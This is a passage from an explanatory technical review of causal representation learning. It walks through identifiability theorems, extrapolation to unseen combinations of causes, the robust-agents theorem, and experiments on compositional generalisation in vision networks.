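where n is the number of latent variables and s is the number that affect no others. The letters e and t count the links and triangles in the graph after someone removes the arrowheads and joins any two causes of a common effect. The three-variable chain has n = 3, e = 2, t = 0 and s = 1, so it already needs 14 environments. If size and age both affected pitch, with no link between them, the number would be 18. The environments also have to differ in sufficiently independent ways, so 14 nearly identical kennels wouldn't do.

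Chen and colleagues need only as many environments as latent variables, but they again assume that f and the causal links are linear. They also assume that at most one noise source is normally distributed, which rules out the round cloud. Unlike an earlier method by Jin and Syrgkanis, theirs allows the noise distribution to differ between environments. As with Ng and colleagues, some variables may stay mixed with direct causes.

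Zhang and colleagues assume that the latent variables are discrete, such as "dog" or "no dog", which removes the need for environments. Two yes-or-no variables have four possible combinations, which form the corners of a square, and a 45-degree turn moves them to positions that no pair of yes-or-no variables can occupy. Other rearrangements of the corners remain possible, so the theorem also assumes that each observed quantity depends on a limited set of latent variables, and that the observed quantities are independent of each other once the latent variables are fixed. Under these assumptions, the latent variables can be recovered up to relabelling, except for a set of parameter values with probability zero.

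The independence assumption suits an exam, where a student's skills are the latent variables and the answers to different questions are the observations. It suits photographs less well because neighbouring pixels share texture, blur and sensor noise, which a short list of yes-or-no causes would hardly account for.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, deal with a different unknown. Their learner receives labels and environments, but not the causal relation between label and features. It chooses among three possibilities:

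- The label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Among recordings with the same label, the representation should then be independent of the environment.
- Features cause the label, and a hidden factor affects those features. Among recordings with the same representation, the label should then be independent of the environment, which is also the idea behind the training method called invariant risk minimisation.
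- Features cause the label, and a hidden factor affects the label and some other features. The representation should then be independent of the environment overall.

The learner is trained to satisfy all three conditions, with most weight on the one it can meet while still predicting the label. This can protect against enforcing the wrong condition, which may remove useful information. The learner doesn't recover the latent variables or the graph among them, so "unknown structure" here means an unknown choice among three options.

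Acartürk and colleagues set a weaker goal, which is to recover a block of variables rather than each variable separately. The block contains every variable that changes in at least one environment. Nothing outside the block may affect anything inside it, and the environments together must shift the block's variables in as many independent directions as there are variables. If the encoder and decoder also reconstruct the data perfectly, and the density ratios depend only on a matching set of the encoder's outputs, those outputs recover the block. In the kennel example, environments that changed dogs' size and pitch in various combinations could separate {size, pitch} from the distance to the microphone, but not size from pitch.

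### Tests on real sensors and simulated robots

Most of these methods have little experimental support outside data that researchers generated. Ng and colleagues test their method on simulations with three latent variables, and Zhang and colleagues use synthetic images and real exam results. Researchers usually cannot score the recovered variables on real data such as exam results, because they don't know the true ones.

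Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this problem by building a system whose causes they controlled. A light source shines through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera. The latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The physics is simple, since the amount of light that gets through depends mainly on the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. A network trained with labels could predict all five variables from the images, so the images contained enough information to recover them.

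None of the three CRL methods they tested consistently recovered what its theorem guarantees. One method used the kind of data that the theorems about interventions require, with 10,000 images from each of six environments. It was scored by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each learned variable to a true one and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. Its MCC was 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator of the apparatus but only 0.285 on the real images. The five runs on real images also produced very different causal graphs.

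Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The method assumes the same latent variables always produce the same image, but the real lights flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise that varies with the filter angles. The other two methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones, so noise cannot be the main reason for their poor results. One of them recovered the colours but not the angles, even though it received sensor readings that were almost exact copies of the angles. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the assumptions did not hold and that training also failed, but they could not separate the two causes.

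Experimenters can use the apparatus to check assumptions about f, such as whether f is free of noise and whether different causes always give different images, but not assumptions about how latent variables affect each other, because they chose those relationships themselves. In ordinary use an engineer can check even less. She can record the same scene twice to measure noise and see that successive video frames are not independent samples, but she cannot check that every latent variable has been intervened on without knowing what the latent variables are.

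This last assumption is an obstacle in practice for experiments on living cells. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) observes that such experiments rarely disturb all the latent causes, so the large part of the cell's activity that does not respond can dominate the learned representation. The paper's method aims only to separate the activity that responds from the rest.

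The standard scores can also be misleading. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, constructed representations with known faults and checked whether the scores detected them. When the latent variables were strongly correlated, the MCC reached 0.97 for representations that still mixed them. Another common score, DCI-D, was perfect for a representation that had lost nine of ten variables. The variables in the light experiment were correlated, so the 0.891 may be somewhat too high. The 0.285 is harder to dismiss, because the graphs disagreed too.

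The robot experiments by Acartürk and colleagues come closer to video, though only in simulation. The task was to recover the six joint angles of an arm from small greyscale images taken by two cameras. In the easier setting, the data satisfied the usual assumptions, including two perfect interventions per joint. The method trained without labels, but then needed 1,000 labelled examples to convert its outputs into angles. Its root-mean-square error was about 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 for the worst. RoboPEPP, a system that learns from labelled poses, had larger errors on every joint when it used 1% of the labels. With 5%, or about 6,500 poses, it was better on four of the six joints, and with all the labels its errors were about 2 to 6 degrees.

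In the harder setting, the arm moved continuously, and in each environment one joint moved most while the others moved slightly. This violated several conditions of the block theorem. The encoder produced 32 numbers, and the method was meant to concentrate the joint information in six of them. Those six explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% when the encoder learned only to reconstruct the images. All 32 together explained 67% with the method and 77% without it, so the encoder kept less joint information overall when the method was used.

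The gain from 23% to 61% is large, but it comes from a single training run per setting, and the block was all six joints. The lighting, background and cameras stayed fixed, so nothing else in the scene varied. The experiment tests whether the method can encode joint angles in six chosen numbers, not whether it can separate them from other things that change. It also doesn't separate one joint from another. Acartürk and colleagues say they used two cameras because a joint consistently hidden from the camera was hard to recover.

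### The range of the observations

Identifiability concerns the observed range. Ng and colleagues, for instance, treat two models as equivalent if they give the same distribution of recordings in the available environments. Such models can still differ on recordings that never occurred in those environments.

Suppose there is one latent variable z, each recording is x = f(z), and the training data only cover values of z from 0 to 1. One model has f(z) = z everywhere. Another has f(z) = z up to 1 and f(z) = z + (z − 1)² above it. The models agree on every training recording, so an encoder can recover z perfectly in training under either. For a new recording with x = 3, the correct answer is z = 3 if the first model is true and z = 2 if the second is, and we cannot tell which is true from any amount of data in the original range. The same ambiguity arises for the bark detector when a puppy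 has a higher voice than any dog in training.

Many theorems, including those of Ng and colleagues and Acartürk and colleagues, avoid the problem by assuming full support, meaning that every combination of latent values has some chance of occurring. No value then lies outside the range, but real data cover a limited range. The simulated robot's joints stayed between fixed angles, and its test for changed conditions shifted the average angle of two joints within those limits.

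Full support can also fail inside the range, when the data lack some combination of causes. Even if the kennel tapes cover every ordinary pitch and loudness, they include no engine with the recorder's hum. The tapes therefore don't determine how that combination would sound, and predicting it requires a further assumption about how f combines its causes.

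## Mathematical results on extending to causes never observed

Two generators can agree on every combination of causes in the training data and still differ on a combination that is missing from it, such as an engine recorded with the kennel recorder's hum. Brady and colleagues call this the problem of OOD identifiability. Solving it requires restricting the generator to a class so narrow that if any two members agree on the seen combinations, up to harmless relabelling, they also agree on the unseen ones.

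### Filling in a missing combination

Suppose the brightness of one pixel depends on which of two animals is in a picture and which of two backgrounds is behind it, and the training data cover three of the four combinations.

| | Snow | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 5 | 6 |
| Penguin | 7 | ? |

If the generator adds a contribution a from the animal and a contribution b from the background, the missing value follows from the other three:

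a(penguin) + b(desert) = 6 + 7 − 5 = 8.

The learner doesn't need the separate contributions. It couldn't recover them from the cells, because raising both animals' contributions by 1 and lowering both backgrounds' by 1 leaves every cell unchanged.

If animal and background may interact freely, the generator can include an extra amount that occurs only for penguins in deserts. The three observed values place no limit on that amount, so the missing value could be anything. A rule in which the contributions multiply rather than add fits the three observed values just as well, but gives a different missing value, 6 × 7/5 = 8.4.

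Besides additivity, the learner needs enough overlap between the combinations it has seen. Without the reading for a camel in snow, it would know only that the two missing cells add up to 13. The kennel owner is in this position, since she has only barks with the hum and engines without it. Sound waves add to a good approximation, so additivity is a reasonable assumption in her case, but she would still need a third type of recording, such as barks without the hum.

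In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues proved a version of this for whole images with continuous latent variables. In their example, the training images show two balls at various heights but never both high at once. A decoder that draws each ball separately and adds the results can still produce an image with both high. In their simulations, a decoder without this restriction neither separated the balls nor produced the new combinations. The theorem also covers multiplication, because taking logarithms turns products into sums, but the learner has to know in advance that logarithms are the right conversion.

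The theorem's assumptions fit photographs less well than images of balls on a blank background. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that the decoders engineers normally use for scenes with several objects are not additive, because they compute how much each object should count at each pixel relative to the others. The theorem also excludes images of two indistinguishable objects, since swapping the objects changes the latent variables but not the picture.

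### Allowing causes to interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extended the result to some causes that do interact. They divide the latent variables into slots, where each slot zₖ is a group of variables that describes one thing, such as an animal or a background. Their generators have the form

f(z) = Σₖ fᵏ(zₖ) + Σ c_α z^α, where the second sum runs over |α| ≤ n.

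The first sum is the additive part, in which each slot has its own function fᵏ. The second is a polynomial of degree at most n, which can multiply variables from different slots. With n = 1 it adds nothing new, so the generator is additive. With n = 2 it allows products of two variables. The case n = 0 is stricter than additivity, because each pixel may depend on only one slot.

A small example shows why limited interactions are still predictable. With two slots of one variable each, let f(z) = f¹(z₁) + f²(z₂) + c z₁z₂. Four seen combinations form a unit square in the plane of z₁ and z₂, with readings of 5 and 9 at two opposite corners and 6 and 7 at the other two. If f were purely additive, the two pairs would have equal sums, but they differ by 5 + 9 − 6 − 7 = 1, so c = 1. The learner can then predict the missing corner of a rectangle three units wide and two high. If the opposite corner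 reads 5 and the other two read 10 and 11, the missing value is 10 + 11 − 5 + (1 × 3 × 2) = 22. An additive generator would have given 16.

The general proof works similarly. As one slot varies, the rate at which the image changes with another slot follows a polynomial of fixed degree, and the values of a polynomial over a short interval determine the whole polynomial.

*Interaction Asymmetry* gives conditions under which a model that separates the slots correctly on the seen combinations will also do so on every recombination of the slot values it has seen. Both the true generator and the model must be smooth, invertible and limited to interactions of degree n everywhere, not only on the seen data. The paper proves this result for n up to 2 and conjectures it for higher n.

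The guarantee covers new combinations of values seen in training, but not new values. The functions fᵏ can have almost any shape, so a puppy's higher voice remains unpredictable. The theorems about interventions cannot fill this gap either, because they mostly constrain how the latent variables are distributed, while generalising to an unseen combination depends on how f behaves where there are no data.

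The paper's title refers to the idea that parts of the same thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things, which is its account of what belongs in one slot. A car can move without changing the street, but if its front half moved without its back half, it would no longer be a car. Different things may interact a little, as when a cylinder's reflection appears on a nearby cube.

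### Constraining a decoder or an encoder

A guarantee like this is useful only if engineers can make a model obey the constraint on combinations it has never seen. The 2024 paper left open how to do this. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady and colleagues compare how hard it is to enforce the constraint on a decoder and on an encoder.

For a decoder, the constraint is simple. In the additive case, changing one slot must have the same effect on the image whatever the other slots contain:

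∂²f/∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0 for any two different slots k and l.

In the table above, replacing the camel with the penguin must add 2 in the desert because it adds 2 in the snow. Engineers can build this constraint in by giving each slot its own network and adding the outputs, or they can penalise violations during training. They don't need a picture of a penguin in a desert for either method, because they can give the decoder any combination of latent values.

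An encoder takes images as input. Pictures of animals on backgrounds form a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel grids, and the corresponding constraint on an encoder applies only along that surface, in its tangent directions. Nobody knows where the surface lies for unseen combinations of animal and background, so an engineer doesn't know in which directions to apply the constraint.

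Brady and colleagues prove that an encoder's behaviour at a single image gives almost no information about whether the encoder is correct. If the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latent variables, almost any first derivatives at that image, combined with any second derivatives, belong to a correct encoder for some generator in the class. Their colour images measure 224 by 224 pixels and contain 150,528 values, which meets this condition for up to 53 latent variables.

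Another approach is to restrict encoders through network design. If a family of encoders includes the inverse of every additive generator and the sum of any two of its own members, it can approximate any continuous function when there are as many pixel values as latent variables, so choosing it rules out nothing. Networks of a fixed size generally don't satisfy the condition about sums, although infinitely wide ones do.

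These theorems show that the right constraint is hard to impose on an encoder, but ordinary training might still happen to produce an encoder that extends correctly. The case n = 0, in which each pixel depends on a single slot, is easier. A correct encoder then has a simpler structure, because each pixel influences only one slot of its output.

### Search and replay

A decoder turns latent values into images, so perception requires running it backwards. Engineers can train an encoder alongside the decoder to do this for familiar images. Brady and colleagues use two methods for unfamiliar combinations.

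When a new image x arrives, the encoder supplies a first guess ẑ, and the learned decoder f̂ turns it into an image. A program then adjusts ẑ in small steps to reduce the squared difference between the two images, ‖x − f̂(ẑ)‖². If the encoder's guess for a penguin in a desert is a camel in a desert, the decoded image will not match, and reducing the mismatch should move the guess towards a penguin. The program also favours latent values to which the label classifier assigns a confident label, to keep the search near slots the classifier was trained on.

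Replay is done in advance. A program takes, for example, the penguin slot from one training image and the desert slot from another, decodes them into an artificial picture, and trains the encoder to recover the original slots from it. Afterwards the encoder can work alone, and any improvement comes from its training on the decoder's pictures.

### Results on animal pictures

Brady and colleagues tested both approaches on PUG, a set of 43,520 photorealistic synthetic images. The images show animals from 32 categories, at most two per image, in five textures and against ten backgrounds. Because these factors are known, the researchers could withhold chosen combinations, such as a blue elephant. An answer counted as correct only if it labelled both animals and the background correctly.

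The researchers first trained encoders from scratch, without search or replay, using either Slot Attention or a transformer to sort an image's contents into slots. The supervised versions learned from labels. The unsupervised version learned to reconstruct images, and the researchers then trained a linear classifier on its slots. All scored close to 100% on seen combinations, but their accuracy on unseen ones varied widely.

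| Unseen combination | Seen images | Unseen images | Slot Attention, supervised | Transformer, supervised | Transformer, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with background | 11,520 | 32,000 | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal with texture | 27,520 | 16,000 | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Animal with animal | 21,760 | 21,760 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The animals never overlap in these pictures, so new pairs of animals correspond to the easy case n = 0, and the high scores in the last row agree with the theory. The contrast with the first row is harder to interpret because the experiment on backgrounds used only 26% of the images for training, compared with 50% for animal pairs and 63% for textures. Part of the difference may therefore come from the amount and variety of training data. The scoring is also strict, since a network that always got two of the three labels right would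 score zero. The factors in PUG are categories, but the theorems assume continuous latent variables, so the guarantees do not strictly apply.

Encoders that other groups had pretrained on large image collections did better. On unseen backgrounds, accuracy rose with encoders pretrained on relatively small collections and rose further with DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which had much more training data. The trend was similar but weaker for textures. Brady and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a missing constraint but requires more data. They acknowledge that the pretrained encoders also differed in design and training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Some of the withheld combinations may also have appeared in the pretraining images.

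Replay raised the unsupervised model's accuracy on unseen backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4% without any new photographs, and search raised it further. Search also improved accuracy on textures, but replay could not, because an animal and its texture share a slot and a program cannot simply recombine them.

It is less clear that the mathematical constraint caused the gains. The main decoder only approximates the required form, through a penalty on pixels that depend on more than one slot. When Brady and colleagues removed the penalty and used a more flexible decoder, replay still reached 78.5%. A decoder without slots gained much less from search, but it also used a different type of network. The results therefore support dividing the representation into slots and training on recombined pictures more strongly than they support the exact constraint.

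Brady and colleagues list several limits of their work. The generator may lie outside the assumed class, for instance when a scene contains complex shadows or reflections. If one object hides most of another, f may not be invertible. The test images are synthetic and simple, because real photographs don't come with a full list of their latent variables. The methods are also slow: a training step took about 55 milliseconds for the supervised encoder and 366 with the decoder added. Search needed 750 steps of about 215 milliseconds for each batch of 32 images, or roughly five seconds per image.

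### Extending to new conditions

The same reasoning applies to predicting the distribution of recordings under a whole condition that nobody has tried, such as a new combination of drugs given to cells. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, describe this as a chain. A condition, which they call an attribute, selects a setting called a modulator. The modulator determines how the latent variables are distributed, and the latent variables produce the recordings in the same way under every condition.

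Their main tool is closely related to the density ratio that helped to separate pitch from distance in the second kennel environment. For a condition a and a baseline a₀, the attribute potential is

Δ(z) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀).

It measures how much more common each latent value becomes under the new condition. Yi and colleagues prove that if two models agree on all the observed conditions, they also agree on an unseen one exactly when their potentials for that condition match after translation between the two sets of latent variables. If a model may assign any modulator to the unseen condition, the potentials need not match, and the recordings could have any distribution the modulators allow. This is the same problem as the free fourth cell in the table.

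One of their solutions is to assume that the potentials add. Suppose half of a kennel's barks are deep under normal conditions, 80% are deep during a throat infection and 40% in cold weather. If the effects add on the logarithmic scale, the probabilities for an infection in cold weather are proportional to

- deep: 0.8 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.64
- high: 0.2 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.24

After the proportions are rescaled to sum to 1, about 73% of the barks should be deep. A learner that only receives recordings can make the corresponding prediction about recordings without recovering the pitch. With ten conditions that can each be on or off, the baseline and the ten single conditions would determine all 1,024 combinations. If pairs of conditions can also interact, the learner needs to observe the 45 pairs as well.

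Additivity is causally justified when each intervention acts on a different latent variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. It is still an assumption about the world, and an infection that deepens voices only in cold weather would violate it.

Another theorem in the paper goes beyond new combinations. If the potentials depend linearly on a known description of the condition, such as a dose, data from two doses can determine the result at a third, even one higher than both. This conclusion depends entirely on the linearity assumption, just as the one in the table depended on additivity.

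Yi and colleagues present theorems but no experiments. They also assume that every latent value remains possible under every condition, which excludes interventions that fix a variable at one exact value, such as playing every bark at the same pitch.

### What robust adaptation implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their proof starts from an agent that already copes with new cases, whereas the earlier results use assumptions about the generator to determine whether a learner can extend to new cases.

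Their measure of success is regret, the expected payoff of the best possible decision rule minus that of the agent's rule. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping its value. They also include mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability.

The proof derives the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides whether to call a vet for a dog it cannot hear. A call earns 1 if the dog has a throat infection and loses 1 if it doesn't, so calling is worthwhile when the chance of infection is above 50%. An experimenter tells the agent that she infected the dog with probability q and otherwise left it alone. If a fraction p of dogs is normally infected, the chance of infection is q + (1 − q)p.

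Someone who knows the payoffs but not p, the normal infection rate, can work out p by raising q until the agent switches to calling the vet. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.02, it might switch when the chance of infection is anywhere from 49% to 51%, and the observer's estimate of p could range from about 18% to 22%.

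Repeating this with interventions on other variables reveals which ones affect which. For instance, if the agent can hear the dog, a hoarse bark is normally evidence of infection. If someone roughens every bark electronically, an agent with low regret has to stop treating hoarseness as evidence. If the agent has zero regret, the observer can recover the full causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, including hidden variables. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer's errors grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

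The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, and it knows which intervention took place. Knowing makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told also falls under the theorem.
- Its decision does not change the environment in a way that affects the payoff. This suits classification but not a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would survive without this assumption.
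- The payoff function is known, each variable has finitely many values, and the list of variables includes all common causes.
- The best decision rule depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The environment is not finely tuned. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the payoff and never its average would leave no trace in the agent's decisions.

The fourth assumption limits what the theorem implies for perception. If a recording is always enough to determine whether a dog is present, and the only changes are in how often dogs and engines occur, then the same rule is best everywhere. A detector could follow that rule perfectly without knowledge of what makes dogs bark. The theorem is relevant when recordings are ambiguous or when the changes affect how causes produce recordings.

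The theorem applies only to agents with low regret across the whole range of interventions, so it does not show that any current system has a causal model. Passing tests on a few new hospitals or cameras is far weaker evidence of one. Richens and Everitt tested their method of recovering the causal model on simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, not on trained perception systems. They expect an agent that handles a smaller range of changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than a full model.

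Even an agent that met the theorem's conditions would have "learned" a causal model only in the sense that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions across all the interventions. The theorem doesn't imply that the network stores a graph, or that a linear probe would find one.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that learns from pairs of features and labels in a single environment. No matter how many pairs it receives, they generally fit "infection causes hoarseness" and "hoarseness causes infection" equally well, although the two call for different decisions after an intervention. Unless further assumptions or data establish the causal direction, no training method can guarantee low regret under both kinds of change. Unlabelled recordings from the new environments can sometimes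 establish it. For example, if a change in the infection rate also changes how often barks are hoarse, that is evidence that infection is the cause.

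## Controlled experiments with images whose causes are known

The theorems about unseen combinations assume a particular kind of generator, so they don't predict what an ordinary network will do without those assumptions built in. Researchers study such networks by training them on rendered pictures in which the researchers set every cause.

The widely used dSprites dataset consists of small black-and-white pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. A program draws each shape at every combination of size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. These settings, called factors, are latent variables whose true values the experimenter knows. She can remove every picture with a square on the right-hand side, train a network on the rest, and test it on the pictures she removed. If the network fails, the cause can't be a new camera or a wrong label, because only the combination of shape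 and position is new.

An experimenter can hold out either a combination of values or a value itself from the training data. If she removes only the squares on the right, the data still include squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so she is testing a new combination of shape and position. If she removes everything on the right, she is testing new positions.

### Whether separating the factors helps

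In a disentangled representation, each number follows a single factor, which is close to what mathematicians mean by recovering the latent variables. Many researchers expected such representations to help models easily handle new combinations of factors. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* using variational autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder are trained together to reproduce input images. Some of the models had a training penalty that encourages disentanglement.

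| Pictures missing from training | What the training set still contained | Did the networks redraw the missing pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipses in the bottom right corner, within certain ranges of size and rotation (1 of 243 blocks of combinations) | The other 242 blocks | Yes |
| All squares in the right half | Squares on the left and other shapes on the right | No |
| Everything in the right half | All shapes on the left | No |

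The more disentangled networks passed the same tests as the less disentangled ones. When the input was a square on the right, the less disentangled networks drew a blob in the correct place, and the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues concluded that the networks passed the easiest test because the ellipses left out of training closely resembled pictures in the training set.

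They also trained a decoder on the true factor values, which amounts to perfect disentanglement, and it still couldn't draw the missing squares. The decoder alone can therefore cause the failure. But a perception system needs an encoder, and a badly redrawn picture doesn't show whether the encoder also failed. Montero, Bowers and colleagues raised this ambiguity in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022).

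*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) also questions how general the result is, noting that Montero's group studied only unsupervised and slot-based networks. It calls holding out one corner of the space of combinations a shallow test, because a test picture may share all but one of its relevant factors with a training picture.

### Values outside the trained range

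Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested encoders directly by training more than 2,000 networks to report the factor values of a picture. They used 17 methods, including training with and without labels and starting from networks pretrained on photographs. They trained on about 30% of the pictures and held out combinations of factor values, values between the trained ones, or values beyond them.

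Accuracy fell with every method, and most on MPI3D, a set of real photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. On Shapes3D, however, which contains rendered pictures of a coloured object in a coloured room, networks mostly generalised to new combinations and in-between values, though not to values outside the training range. Schott and colleagues suggest that the networks succeeded because the floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot.

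When only one factor had a new value, the networks usually still reported the others correctly. Given a heart larger than any in training, they could report its position but not its size. Their errors also had a consistent direction. For each new value, Schott and colleagues computed

r = |prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|.

If the training sizes average 2 and a network predicts 3 for a heart of size 5, then r = (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. Nearly all the values of r were between 0 and 1, so the predictions were too close to the training average. Networks with different designs made similar errors.

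More disentangled representations tended to give better results here, with a correlation of 0.63, but methods that aim for disentanglement did worse overall than ordinary training with labels. A readout trained on the true factor values, reordered and with some signs flipped, handled the new cases almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in getting the factors out of the pixels.

### A grid of digits and colours

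These studies left open whether ordinary networks would handle new combinations if they saw enough of the others. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied this systematically. They chose two factors, such as a handwritten digit and its colour, and gave each n values. In training, each value appears in k combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

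| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | seen | seen | – | – |
| 1 | – | seen | seen | – |
| 2 | – | – | seen | seen |
| 3 | seen | – | – | seen |

In general, the network trains on n × k combinations and is tested on n × (n − k) new ones. Coverage here means the share used in training, k/n. Other factors, such as position, vary freely within each combination.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to report both factors. They kept the version from each training run that scored best on the test set, so their accuracies are optimistic. With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was nearly perfect on the combinations it had seen, but its accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78 points on new combinations.

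That leaves accuracy at roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. The network probably used colour as evidence about the digit. If red appears in training only with 0 and 1, then red is evidence against 2, but every red digit in the test is a 2. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell much less, by between 3 and 17 points.

### More pictures and more combinations

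Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the number of training pictures while keeping the combinations the same, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80 points. This matters because engineers often respond to a failure by collecting more data.

This test was almost bound to fail because it used n = 3 and k = 1, so each digit had its own colour and colour predicted the label perfectly. A repeat on the MPI3D photographs is more informative because it used k = 2, so colour no longer determined shape. Additional pictures didn't help there either.

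Training on more combinations did help. In two experiments on coloured digits, each with 60,000 training pictures, accuracy on new combinations was 66% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours during training, and 95% when each appeared in eight. Accuracy also rose when the researchers increased n and kept k fixed, even though this lowers coverage, so the variety of values seems to matter as well as the share of combinations seen.

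Changing the type of network had a less consistent effect. A vision transformer trained from scratch scored higher than ResNet-50 on the digits at 40% coverage (71% to 66%) but lower on irregular coloured shapes at 92% coverage (66% to 80%). With twice as many pictures of those shapes, the transformer scored 57%.

### Additive representations

A network could handle a new combination if its internal representation were linearly factored, meaning that the representation of a coloured digit is the sum of a vector for the digit and a vector for the colour:

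u(digit, colour) = u(digit) + u(colour).

This is the additive assumption from the penguin table, now applied to the network's representation rather than to the pixels. Suppose the network represents each picture by two numbers, and three combinations from the grid have these values:

- green 0: (3, 1)
- green 1: (5, 2)
- blue 1: (4, 5)

For the digit 1, changing green to blue adds (−1, 3). If the representation is additive, the same change must apply to 0. Green 0 is at (3, 1), so blue 0 is at (3, 1) + (−1, 3) = (2, 4), even though the training set contained no blue 0.

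A classifier can recognise the digit using a weighted sum that the colour change does not affect. Three times the first number plus the second is such a sum, since 3 × (−1) + 3 = 0. It gives 10 for green 0 and 17 for both green 1 and blue 1. The new combination, blue 0, also gives 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, so a classifier with a threshold halfway between 10 and 17 recognises it as a 0.

Now suppose the representation isn't additive and blue 0 is at (6, 1). The weighted sum is 19, and the classifier outputs "1". The representation still distinguishes the digits, because in all four pictures the second number is 1 for a 0 and at least 2 for a 1. But an engineer would have to see a blue 0 to know to use this rule instead.

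Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is perfectly additive, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others, however many digits and colours there are. The digit and colour vectors must also point in enough different directions, or a change of colour could look the same as a change of digit. With n digits and n colours, this takes 2n − 1 dimensions, or seven for the four-by-four grid.

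As in the penguin table, the seen combinations must also overlap enough. The grid above links all its rows and columns in a ring. If 0 and 1 appeared only in red and green, and 2 and 3 only in blue and yellow, each value would still appear in two combinations, but no seen combination would connect the two groups.

### How the structure develops as coverage rises

Uselis and colleagues tested whether trained networks have this structure by fitting a sum of factor vectors to the networks' features and measuring the share of the features' variation that the sum explains (R²). They also trained linear probes on pictures of all the combinations, including those missing from the networks' training data, to check whether the features contained the information at all.

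| Coverage | Accuracy of a probe that saw all combinations | Additive structure | Network's accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
| About 25–75% | About 100% | Partial | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The boundaries are rough, and the paper puts the start of the middle phase at 25% in one place and 10% in another. In that phase the network's features distinguish every digit and colour, but the network makes many mistakes on new combinations. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of compositional generalisation if the probe was trained on all the combinations.

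Additive structure and accuracy rise together, but coverage could cause both. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) supports a closer link. It proves that if a linear classifier on a network's features succeeds on every combination, the features must be additive and the directions for different factors must be at right angles. The proof covers factors with two values each. It also requires the classifier to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on, a condition the paper calls an idealisation.

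### Partial success in CLIP and DINOv2

Uselis and colleagues (2025) also tested existing networks pretrained on large image collections, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. They estimated a vector for each factor value from two combinations containing that value, then used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. If the features were perfectly additive, this method would classify all of them correctly.

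The best network exceeded 90% on at least one factor in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and rotation. On the MPI3D photographs, all the networks were almost perfect on colour but worse on shape.

Small classifiers trained on the frozen features also needed broad coverage. As coverage rose from 25% to 93%, accuracy on the irregular shapes rose from 70% to 95% with DINOv2 features and from 64% to 84% with CLIP features. Pretraining gave both an advantage over a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but some of that advantage may come from similar combinations in the pretraining data, which the researchers could not control.

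### New viewpoints and other new values

Training data that covers many combinations of values still lacks values outside its range. Fewer recent experiments test new values than new combinations, and some of them test image generators rather than perception systems. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators to draw circles of a requested size. One trained on radii from 9 to 16 succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on radii from 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32. The range of sizes they could draw extended somewhat past the training range and shifted with it. In a similar test with numbers of objects outside the training range, accuracy was 52.5% across three training runs, one of which failed on every such number except zero.

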